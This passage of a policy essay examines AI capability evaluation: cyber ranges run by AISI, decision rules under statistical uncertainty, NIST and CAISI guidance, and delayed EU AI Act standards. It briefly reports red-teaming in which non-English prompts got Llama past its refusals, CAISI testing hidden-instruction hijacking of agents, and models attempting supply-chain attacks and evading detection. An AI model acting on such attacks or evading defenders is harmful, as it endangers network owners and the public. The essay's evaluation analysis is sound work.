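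AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. A test builder had in effect decided how much risk to strangers on the internet was tolerable, probably without thinking of it in those terms. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its work around 1 October with tighter network controls and live monitoring. Mathur reports that the Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off. Testing offline is safer, but it may understate what a model could do for an attacker who let it download tools and look things up.

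Test designers also have to decide whether anyone defends the network. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and on The Last Ones a model was not penalised for setting off alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders, and Irregular's results suggest why. In its shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, against Sol's 51%. A range without defenders therefore doesn't test evasion, a skill that has barely improved. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study using an open set of ranges, also found that models left warning signs when they faced defences. Building a realistic security team into a range is a technical problem, but whether the threshold should assume a defended victim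 is a policy question that depends partly on how many organisations have a security team.

### Drawing out the model's ability

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little time. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. A cap of 50 million would probably have stopped at least half of its runs, and the main reported result would have been that the model sometimes succeeds.

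For tracking progress over the years, AISI uses a much lower cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but it keeps their scores comparable. Both limits are sensible for their purposes. Neither answers how much the attacker in the threat model can spend, which the threshold should state. (At a median of $168 a run, cost would deter very few criminals.)

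Test results also depend on the version of the model. An earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while a later version completed it in 6 of 10 and also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to Engadget, AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum, and better software around the model or a human guiding it could raise them. Evaluators can therefore show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

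### Scoring and uncertainty

AISI scored models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, by how often they completed it and by how many steps they completed on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in the first evaluation. The average is better for tracking progress because it changes before any model completes the attack. The completion rate is a closer measure of harm, since an attacker who gets two-thirds of the way may have gained little.

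Someone also has to decide how reliably a model must complete a task before it counts as able to do it. AISI's main measure of progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. But an attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower success rate. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the first failure alerts the victim, the attacker may get only one attempt, with a 30% chance of success. The right success rate depends on the threat model, so the evaluator shouldn't have to choose it alone.

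A small number of runs leaves a wide margin of error. A standard exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Chance could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, although the later version's success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy, the interval is about 74% to 100%.

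These calculations are valid only if the runs are independent. In AISI's July incident, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. RAND also observed a model exploiting a different model's progress on the same target. Evaluators have to reset the targets and close such channels, because otherwise eleven of twelve successes may be largely copies of the first.

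The intervals also cover only one network. NIST's AI 800-3 uses statistical models to estimate "generalised accuracy", meaning how well a model would do on the wider population of questions that a benchmark samples. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. No such method can estimate how well a model would do on other networks from a test with only one, because twelve runs on Zero Energy contain no information about how much networks differ. AISI has a similar problem with its long tasks. Only six in its suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can't show the limit of the model's ability.

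The last step is to interpret the scores. Because of the router mistake on Zero Energy, the models in effect started inside the network. AISI plans to address the technical problem in the next version by testing one starting position outside the network and one inside. But OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "end-to-end" attacks, and the Zero Energy result is much better evidence of a complete attack if "end-to-end" can include attacks that start inside the victim's network. OpenAI wrote the phrase, so AISI can't settle what it covers by running the test again.

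### Forty-five successes in a hundred

Suppose the threshold-setter has specified everything discussed so far, and a model crosses the threshold if its true success rate on a fixed range is 50% or more. The model succeeds in 45 of 100 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 55%. Because that interval includes 50%, the runs don't settle whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Testing laboratories in other fields face this problem whenever a measurement falls close to a legal limit. They use a decision rule, fixed in advance, to turn the uncertain measurement into a verdict. These rules often include a guard band, a safety margin between the limit and the result the laboratory will accept. Here are four rules a laboratory could apply to the model.

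| Decision rule | Condition | Verdict on 45 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | Compare the measured rate with 50% | Not crossed, since 45% is below 50% |
| Guard band that protects the public | Clear the model only if the whole interval is below 50% | Not cleared, since the interval reaches 55% |
| Guard band that protects the developer | Declare a crossing only if the whole interval is above 50% | Not crossed, since the interval starts at 36% |
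| Three outcomes | Give a verdict only if the whole interval is on one side of 50% | No verdict until there are more runs |

The rules differ in which mistakes they allow. Suppose a model's true success rate is 55%, which is over the threshold. Under simple acceptance, an evaluator would wrongly clear it about 13% of the time by chance. Under the guard band that protects the public, the evaluator clears a model only if it has 40 successes or fewer, which reduces the chance of wrongly clearing this model to about 0.2%. But a model with a true rate of 45%, which is under the threshold, would be cleared only about 18% of the time. Under the guard band that protects the developer, the evaluator would fail to identify the 55% model as over the threshold more than four times in five.

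More runs would narrow the interval. If the measured rate stayed at 45%, it would take about 385 runs to bring the whole interval below 50%. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, those would cost about $65,000, which a government can afford. If the measured rate were 49%, it would take around 9,600 runs and $1.6 million. But extra runs only reduce random error. They don't correct a measured rate that is too low because the model needed better tools or a bigger budget, which is a reason to lean towards the stricter rule when the harm is severe.

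Whoever sets the threshold should also set the decision rule, because the rule determines whether the public or the developer bears the risk when results are uncertain. Statisticians at a testing body can work out the error rates and the number of runs, but they have no special authority to say that a 13% chance of clearing a dangerous model is acceptable. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, similarly requires laboratories that give pass-or-fail verdicts to agree the rule with the customer, unless the specification already contains one. The rule, like the threshold, has to be set before the test so that nobody can choose it to suit the result.

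OpenAI tightened security because it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It was in effect using a guard band that protects the public, though it chose that rule itself.

### Scores that trigger nothing

Without a threshold, people may not know what to do with the result of even a well-built test. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy turned out to be wrong, but no one is obliged to act just because a forecast was wrong.

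DualChem is a more typical example. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it with CAISI to measure how much models help with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 models tested were generally about 50% accurate on its 600 questions, and the best about 67%. Models often answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. FedScoop mentions no score at which CAISI or a developer would have to act. If next year's best model scores 80%, some officials will call it alarming, others will point out that chemistry textbooks are accurate too, and the benchmark will not help them decide who is right.

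Some testing has to come before thresholds, because nobody can set a sensible limit on an ability they have never measured. The results can also be useful to people other than regulators. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But that advice was for potential victims and didn't address what should happen to the model. An evaluator who wants a test to inform a decision about the model needs to know beforehand which decision it is.

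### Benchmarks that become standards by default

When no public body has chosen a standard test, a popular benchmark tends to become the standard. ExploitBench is a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack. AISI and CAISI used it in their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score on it. Two governments and a leading developer were therefore using the same measure, apparently without any standards body adopting it. But the benchmark can't distinguish a model that scores 100% from a stronger one, so it can no longer measure progress beyond that level.

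Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, argue that lasting benchmarks define what counts as progress and so direct the research that follows. They built a simulation to study such effects. Six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers interact over 40 monthly rounds. Each company has some level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Each benchmark weights the areas differently, and companies have to infer the weights, partly from their scores. The main outcome is a gap:

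Gap = published benchmark score − satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match the benchmark

The researchers compared fully public benchmarks with fully private ones, whose questions and weights the companies never see. They ran each condition 50 times with every actor following simple rules, and 10 times with language models deciding for companies, funders and the regulator. In the runs with language models, secrecy shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, as one would expect, because it is hard to train for questions nobody has seen. It widened the gap on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the rule-based runs, secrecy shrank the gap on nine benchmarks.

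The widening came from a mismatch between the hidden and public questions. The hidden version of the clinical benchmark gave somewhat less credit for knowledge and more for reasoning, where the companies were already strong, so their scores rose without making consumers better off.

Dave and colleagues set the weights in their model by hand, and they represent secrecy mostly as a change in those weights. When they counted only the consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction. The simulation covers a market driven by leaderboards and leaves out the dangerous-capability tests that developers use for release decisions. It doesn't show how a benchmark gains its authority. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say that it doesn't predict any real market.

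The hypothesis is still relevant to government testing, which is moving towards secret questions. Scale kept the DualChem data private so that models could not train on it. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on withheld datasets, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. Secrecy makes it harder to train for a test, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that the test measures the wrong thing. An independent reviewer with access to the hidden questions could check whether the test measures what it is supposed to.

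### What the official guidance covers

NIST's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, covers the middle of this process. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft's advice to evaluators. They should write down what they want to measure, how they or others will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures the target directly or is only a proxy. They should take particular care in deciding whether to allow internet access, since a model may look up the answers. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. According to the draft, automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with checkable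 answers, but work less well where people take part or conditions keep changing.

This is good advice, and the first item would prevent many of the problems with tests like DualChem if evaluators followed it. But a voluntary guide to measurement can't supply the decision that the measurements are meant to inform. Commenters have also asked for a wider scope. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a submission from Princeton, urges NIST to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy, which would be especially useful for threat models in which the attacker gets only one try. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on a separate draft about measuring how much AI helps people, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

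The international network of government AI testing bodies has taken a similar approach. Its members met industry and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the consensus is preliminary and reflects much of CAISI's own work, including the draft of AI 800-2.

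The network, abbreviated NAAIMES, published a fuller best-practice document in July. NAAIMES (2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, adversarial testing of safeguards, or tests of AI agents. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but it leaves their reliability, the software around them and the design of their sandboxes to other guides. The narrow scope is understandable, because ten governments will find it easier to agree on how to run a test than on what the test should show. But the agreed practices largely do not cover a range like Zero Energy, or the stages at which test builders are most likely to settle policy questions by accident.

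### An exercise that tested the guidance

Testing can also reveal faults in the rules. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Teams deliberately tried to make AI systems misbehave, including Meta's Llama language model and a tool that generates video avatars. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, such as by leaking personal data or helping to plan cyberattacks. One participant said that prompts in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi and Telugu were especially effective at getting Llama to give forbidden answers.

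The teams organised their work around NIST AI 600-1, the agency's own guidance on the risks of generative AI. They found some of its risk categories useful and others too unclear to apply. Standard setters need this kind of evidence and can hardly get it by rereading their own rules, because a category may look clear until someone has to decide whether a particular output belongs in it.

NIST finished the report near the end of the Biden administration but never published it. According to MPost, it was one of several NIST AI documents held back because they might conflict with the new administration's policy. Participants gave different explanations, including a move away from topics associated with diversity and a greater focus on extreme risks such as weapons of mass destruction. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for a similar exercise.

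NIST wrote the guidance and helped run the exercise, so it could still learn from the results, but companies using AI 600-1 and other countries' institutes could not. By contrast, AISI published the faults in its own set-up within weeks of its July 2026 incident, so other evaluators could check their tests for the same mistakes. But AISI did this voluntarily, and a future government could decide against publication unless the law requires it.

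## Writing standards before the test methods are settled: the European Union

The EU made some AI testing a legal duty before anyone had agreed on the methods. The AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", without giving a level or a way to measure it. The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and policing. The second is systems that affect the safety of products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

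### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The EU has divided this kind of work in the same way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements", which state the result a product must achieve, and standards organisations supply the technical detail. In the AI Act, the essential requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also requires providers to run a quality management system. The detail then arrives in five steps:

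1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request, which names the articles to cover and sets a deadline.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. An annex to each standard shows which clause supports which legal provision.
3. National standards bodies and anyone else who is interested comment in a public enquiry. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.
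4. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The European Commission described its role in the standards work in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They advise on the law but have no vote and do no drafting. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite its technical content.

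Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the presumption is valuable because, without a standard, a provider has to defend every part of its own method and every assessor has to judge unfamiliar evidence. The standards remain voluntary, and a provider that follows one is still responsible for complying with the law.

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves. The Act requires a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates for third-party assessments, only for some biometric systems and for products whose own laws call for one. Notified bodies have had serious failures with medical devices, and missing standards could give them more work. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's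 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can skip it only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, for all of the Act's requirements on the system. Until those exist, the manufacturer needs a notified body, and that body also has no common standard to assess against.

### Three years to the first standard

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials that September, reports that a new request in the second quarter of 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. By September the committee expected its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The presentation attributes the delay to the technical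 difficulty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

The drafts were also weak. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them for the Commission. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The Commission also rejected using the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, which would have been the obvious way to save time. It concluded that the standard and the Act had different aims and different definitions of "risk". ISO management standards broadly address risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people.

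On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the duties, as Euronews (2025) reported. That same week, at a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen, it pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The proposal became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons, given in the recitals, include the late standards, missing guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The late standards would have been a serious problem by themselves, because the Commission had not yet cited a single AI Act standard when the regulation took effect on 27 July,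 six days before the old start date.

The first citation came in October. It was for EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC had adopted on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The other main standards are less advanced. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list the drafts as they stood in January 2026. Later documents, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the catalogue entries iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, show which have moved since. (The prefix "pr" marks a draft.)

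| Standard | Article of the Act | Latest recorded stage | Projected publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | 17 | Cited; applicable since 14 October 2026 | – |
| prEN 18228, risk management | 9 | Public enquiry, May 2026 | – |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | 15 | Public enquiry, 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | 12 | Public enquiry, 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
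| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | 15 | Working draft, January 2026 | – |
| prEN 18284, dataset quality | 10 | Working draft, January 2026 | – |
| prEN 18283, bias | 10 | Working draft, January 2026 | – |

In January, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since limited it to logging, so the numbers of related drafts may have changed too. The logging draft reached enquiry more than 15 months late, and the cybersecurity draft more than eight months late. However, the projected dates may be too pessimistic. When EN 18286 went to enquiry in October 2025, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* gave its publication date as 31 January 2027, but the standard came out about six months before that.

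After a standard is published, the Commission still has to cite it, which took about three months for EN 18286. If the logging standard is published in May 2027 and citation takes as long, providers will have roughly three months to adopt the cited version before their duties begin.

### Why the standards prescribe procedure

Even a finished standard may leave the hardest question about accuracy open. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app with a claimed 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that an app could score about as well by classifying everyone as healthy.

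Here is an invented example with numbers. Suppose 100,000 people use an app and 200 of them have melanoma.

| App | Melanomas found | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "healthy" | 0 | 200 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Cautious app | 180 | 20 | 5,000 | 95.0% |
| Sparing app | 120 | 80 | 200 | 99.7% |

The useless app is the most accurate. Choosing between the other two requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is. The cautious app finds 60 more cancers but also raises 4,800 more false alarms, or 80 for each extra cancer. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than 80 unnecessary trips to the doctor should prefer it.

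Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. The Act requires providers to document their metrics, explain why they are appropriate, and report the expected accuracy overall and for the groups the system will affect. The accuracy standard should explain how to do this. The researchers doubt the standard will settle the choice between the two apps, because European standards bodies usually avoid contested value judgements and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses. They expect it to support "procedural compliance" and leave the main choices to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the law.

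Bisconti and Galisai reach a similar conclusion from the engineering side. A general standard has to cover both content moderation and medical diagnosis, but a miss rate that is tolerable in moderation could be deadly in diagnosis. AI systems are also usually part of a larger system, so the harm from a false alarm depends partly on how the doctor or maintenance crew responds, which the provider may not control.

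If a provider has followed such a standard well, an assessor can confirm that it chose its metrics for stated reasons, tested on suitable data, and met its own acceptance level. The assessor can also reject a poorly justified metric, such as plain accuracy for a rare disease. But two providers could choose opposite trade-offs, as the cautious and sparing apps do, and both pass. EN 18286 supports an even narrower conclusion because it concerns the provider's organisation. A company that follows it gains a presumption about its quality management system, but not about its product's accuracy.

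It is probably right that JTC 21 doesn't decide how many missed cancers are acceptable. The committee is not elected, and outsiders can't easily find out who its experts work for, because the online platform for its documents shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the work. The Commission, which holds no official figures, replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey by a JTC 21 task group. The Ombudsman found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026) but asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

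If the committee doesn't choose the level, though, the provider chooses it by default for many Annex III uses, because no other body has been given the job. In most cases, the provider also checks its own compliance.

### A different route for general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term that several parties help define. The Act describes it broadly, as a risk from the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Nannini and colleagues explain that a model falls into the category if the Commission designates it or if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), a threshold that doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

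A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, directs developers that sign it to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. So legislators defined the broad concept, the Code's drafters chose the main threats, and companies still set their own thresholds.

Like the standards, the Code is partly procedural. One commitment requires a developer to decide who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, covers how developers should interpret that commitment. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. Clear responsibilities are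 useful, but a developer could complete the checklist and still set its cyber threshold too high.

Developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate. But following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity, so it has less legal force than a cited standard. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity through a formal implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of the code's adequacy, after taking account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives.

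Testing starts with the developers. The Act requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing, and the Code also asks for independent outside evaluators in many cases. Several public bodies can then become involved:

- **The AI Office** can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act, if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
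- **The scientific panel**, a group of independent experts, advises the Office and can alert it to a possible systemic risk. An alert can prompt an evaluation.
- **Contracted evaluators** can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this, including members of the panel.
- **The Joint Research Centre**, the Commission's in-house science service, provides technical support. Its staff also took part in the February 2025 review of the draft standards.

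These powers are stronger than those AISI has under its voluntary agreements. The Omnibus extended the Office's reach to most AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises, order access, appoint outside auditors and impose fines. If such a system needs third-party assessment before it goes on sale, the Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must assign the work to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly. The Commission can withdraw the job at once if the body does it badly, which may offset some of the pressure to please the provider.

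However, the Office's legal powers don't guarantee that it has the engineers to use them. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, and its recitals mention enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. This suggests that legislators weren't confident the Office already had these resources and staff.

The Office also has a potential conflict of interest. It helps draw up the Code, belongs to the institution that judges whether the Code is adequate, evaluates models and enforces the rules. If its tests revealed a serious danger that the Code had missed, it would have to admit that an approved Code was inadequate. The panel's power to raise an alert is a useful check because the panel didn't approve the Code and so has less reason to avoid finding fault with it.

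### Ways to fill the gap, and what they cost

Bisconti and Galisai propose writing standards in layers. A general standard would define families of tests and the evidence a provider must keep, and sector standards would add the thresholds. For example, a general robustness standard might define how to test a model on unfamiliar data, and a clinical standard might set the minimum share of sick patients that a triage system must identify. Laboratories could use the same tools in several sectors, while people who understand the harms in each sector would set the thresholds.

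The drawback is that this takes more committees and more time. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together, but according to the recitals, these should build on standards it has already cited. So far, only one is available. Authorities would also have to understand both layers, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that each layer might leave a particular check to the other. A sector committee may be no more entitled than JTC 21 to decide how many patients a system can miss, so a health regulator should approve that number.

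The Omnibus removes machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery law. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Commission could also write "common specifications" itself, which would give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. This might be quicker, and the public would know who had made the choices. But the Commission would lose some of the expertise and industry support that come with a committee, and it would be writing requirements that its own AI Office enforces for some systems. In February 2026 it had no plans to write common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It was considering filling the gaps with guidance, which is easier to issue and change but doesn't give providers the presumption they want.

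Another option is to publish sooner and correct later. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to do this. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would comment before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The standards were meant to be available by the fourth quarter of 2026, but the projected dates for cybersecurity and logging are later.

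This approach could put known faults into the first edition. A reviewer might show in the enquiry that a test doesn't measure robustness, and the test could still appear unchanged and gain legal effect once the Commission cited it. The first edition would in practice be provisional, but providers would get the same presumption as from a mature standard. It would be safer to fix a date for the revision and cite only the parts that had attracted no serious technical objection. (EU law allows the Commission to cite a standard with restrictions.)

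The EU has mostly chosen to wait, which spares companies from guessing at a method and then rebuilding their systems when the standard arrives. But for another 16 months, people will apply for jobs and loans through systems that don't have to meet the high-risk duties. Even after that, a system already on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling further units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Each postponement therefore exempts more systems and gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline.

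### The argument over early standards

People who want to wait longer worry that early standards will make bad methods permanent. Nannini and colleagues give the example of prEN 18282, a draft cybersecurity standard. Surveys of attacks on AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, came out too late for its drafting, and as of January 2026 the draft did not yet reflect them. Once the Commission cites a standard, providers have a strong incentive to follow it and little incentive to use a better test that brings no extra legal protection. Revision may also be slow, since more than three years passed between the Commission's request and the first citation.

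Bisconti and Galisai accept that the test methods are immature. The same model can give different answers to the same question, benchmarks often reward superficial patterns, and frequent updates can make a test result obsolete. They still think standards are necessary, because otherwise every provider will invent its own proof of safety and nobody will be able to compare the results. Even before anyone has found the best benchmark, a standard can require measured properties to stay stable under controlled changes, without requiring identical outputs. It can also require confidence intervals, a record of what the tests left out, and a rule, fixed in advance, for when an update triggers a new evaluation.

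The disagreement is partly about what the standard would fix in place. Suppose a committee had written a cyber standard in early 2025 that used expert capture-the-flag puzzles as its test. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could solve most of AISI's expert puzzles, so the standard would have been out of date before most providers had adopted it. But if the committee had required evaluators to report the model's computing budget, tools and internet access, and whether anyone defended the network, the standard would still be useful for Zero Energy.

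This favours early standards for reporting, record-keeping and retesting, with the specific tests in a separate document that experts can replace quickly. The argument for waiting is stronger when a standard would certify that a particular score is safe, because an error there could give legal protection to a dangerous product. Even then, member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a provider that benefits from an easy test has little reason to report it. Evaluation bodies are better placed to find these faults, but the five-step process doesn't require JTC 21 to seek their test results before it finishes a draft.

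## Letting one body set the threshold and judge against it: the United States

In the United States, many of the people who write guidance on testing AI also run tests, so they can update the guidance when they find a fault without going through another organisation. In June 2026 President Trump combined the two roles more closely for cyber risk. He told the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also works on computer security, to set a secret threshold for dangerous models. The NSA probably also decides which models cross it.

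### NIST's two AI groups

NIST (2026) described its AI work in a March update for its advisers. Its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) handles broad guidance and standards, including "zero drafts", early texts on testing and documentation that NIST plans to submit to standards organisations. CAISI tests frontier models for general ability, for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and for resistance to attacks on AI agents.

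In practice the two groups' work overlaps. ITL runs its own evaluation programmes, including one for AI-generated text, images and video. CAISI writes guidance, such as the draft guide to benchmark evaluations and a report on monitoring AI systems after release. In March it was also planning guidelines on securing agents.

CAISI already had testing experience relevant to those guidelines. It had built a replica of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files, to study whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent. It had also built a system that searches for increasingly strong attacks, because security benchmarks often overestimate how well models hold up against attackers who adapt. A standards body without a laboratory would have had to learn this from someone else.

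CAISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements also waive the terms of service so that CAISI can try to break the safeguards. It shares the results with the developers in confidence. CAISI also chairs a task force called TRAINS, in which agencies including the NSA and the Department of Energy pool their expertise to test for national security risks.

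Officials disagree about which of CAISI's jobs matters most. At a House hearing in early 2026, covered in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, CAISI's main supporter in the House, called its evaluations essential to regulators of particular industries.

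Neither CAISI nor the rest of NIST is independent of the White House. CAISI's stated aims include promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. CAISI took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

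### What a CAISI evaluation can show

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (1 May 2026), CAISI estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's own figures showed it matching models only about two months old. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek had reported benchmarks on which its model did well, while two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were not public.

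| Model | GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | PortBench (CAISI's private software test) | Overall ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 78% | 1260 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 60% | 999 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 44% | 800 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87% | 41% | 749 |

The overall score comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

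Chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, which means its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

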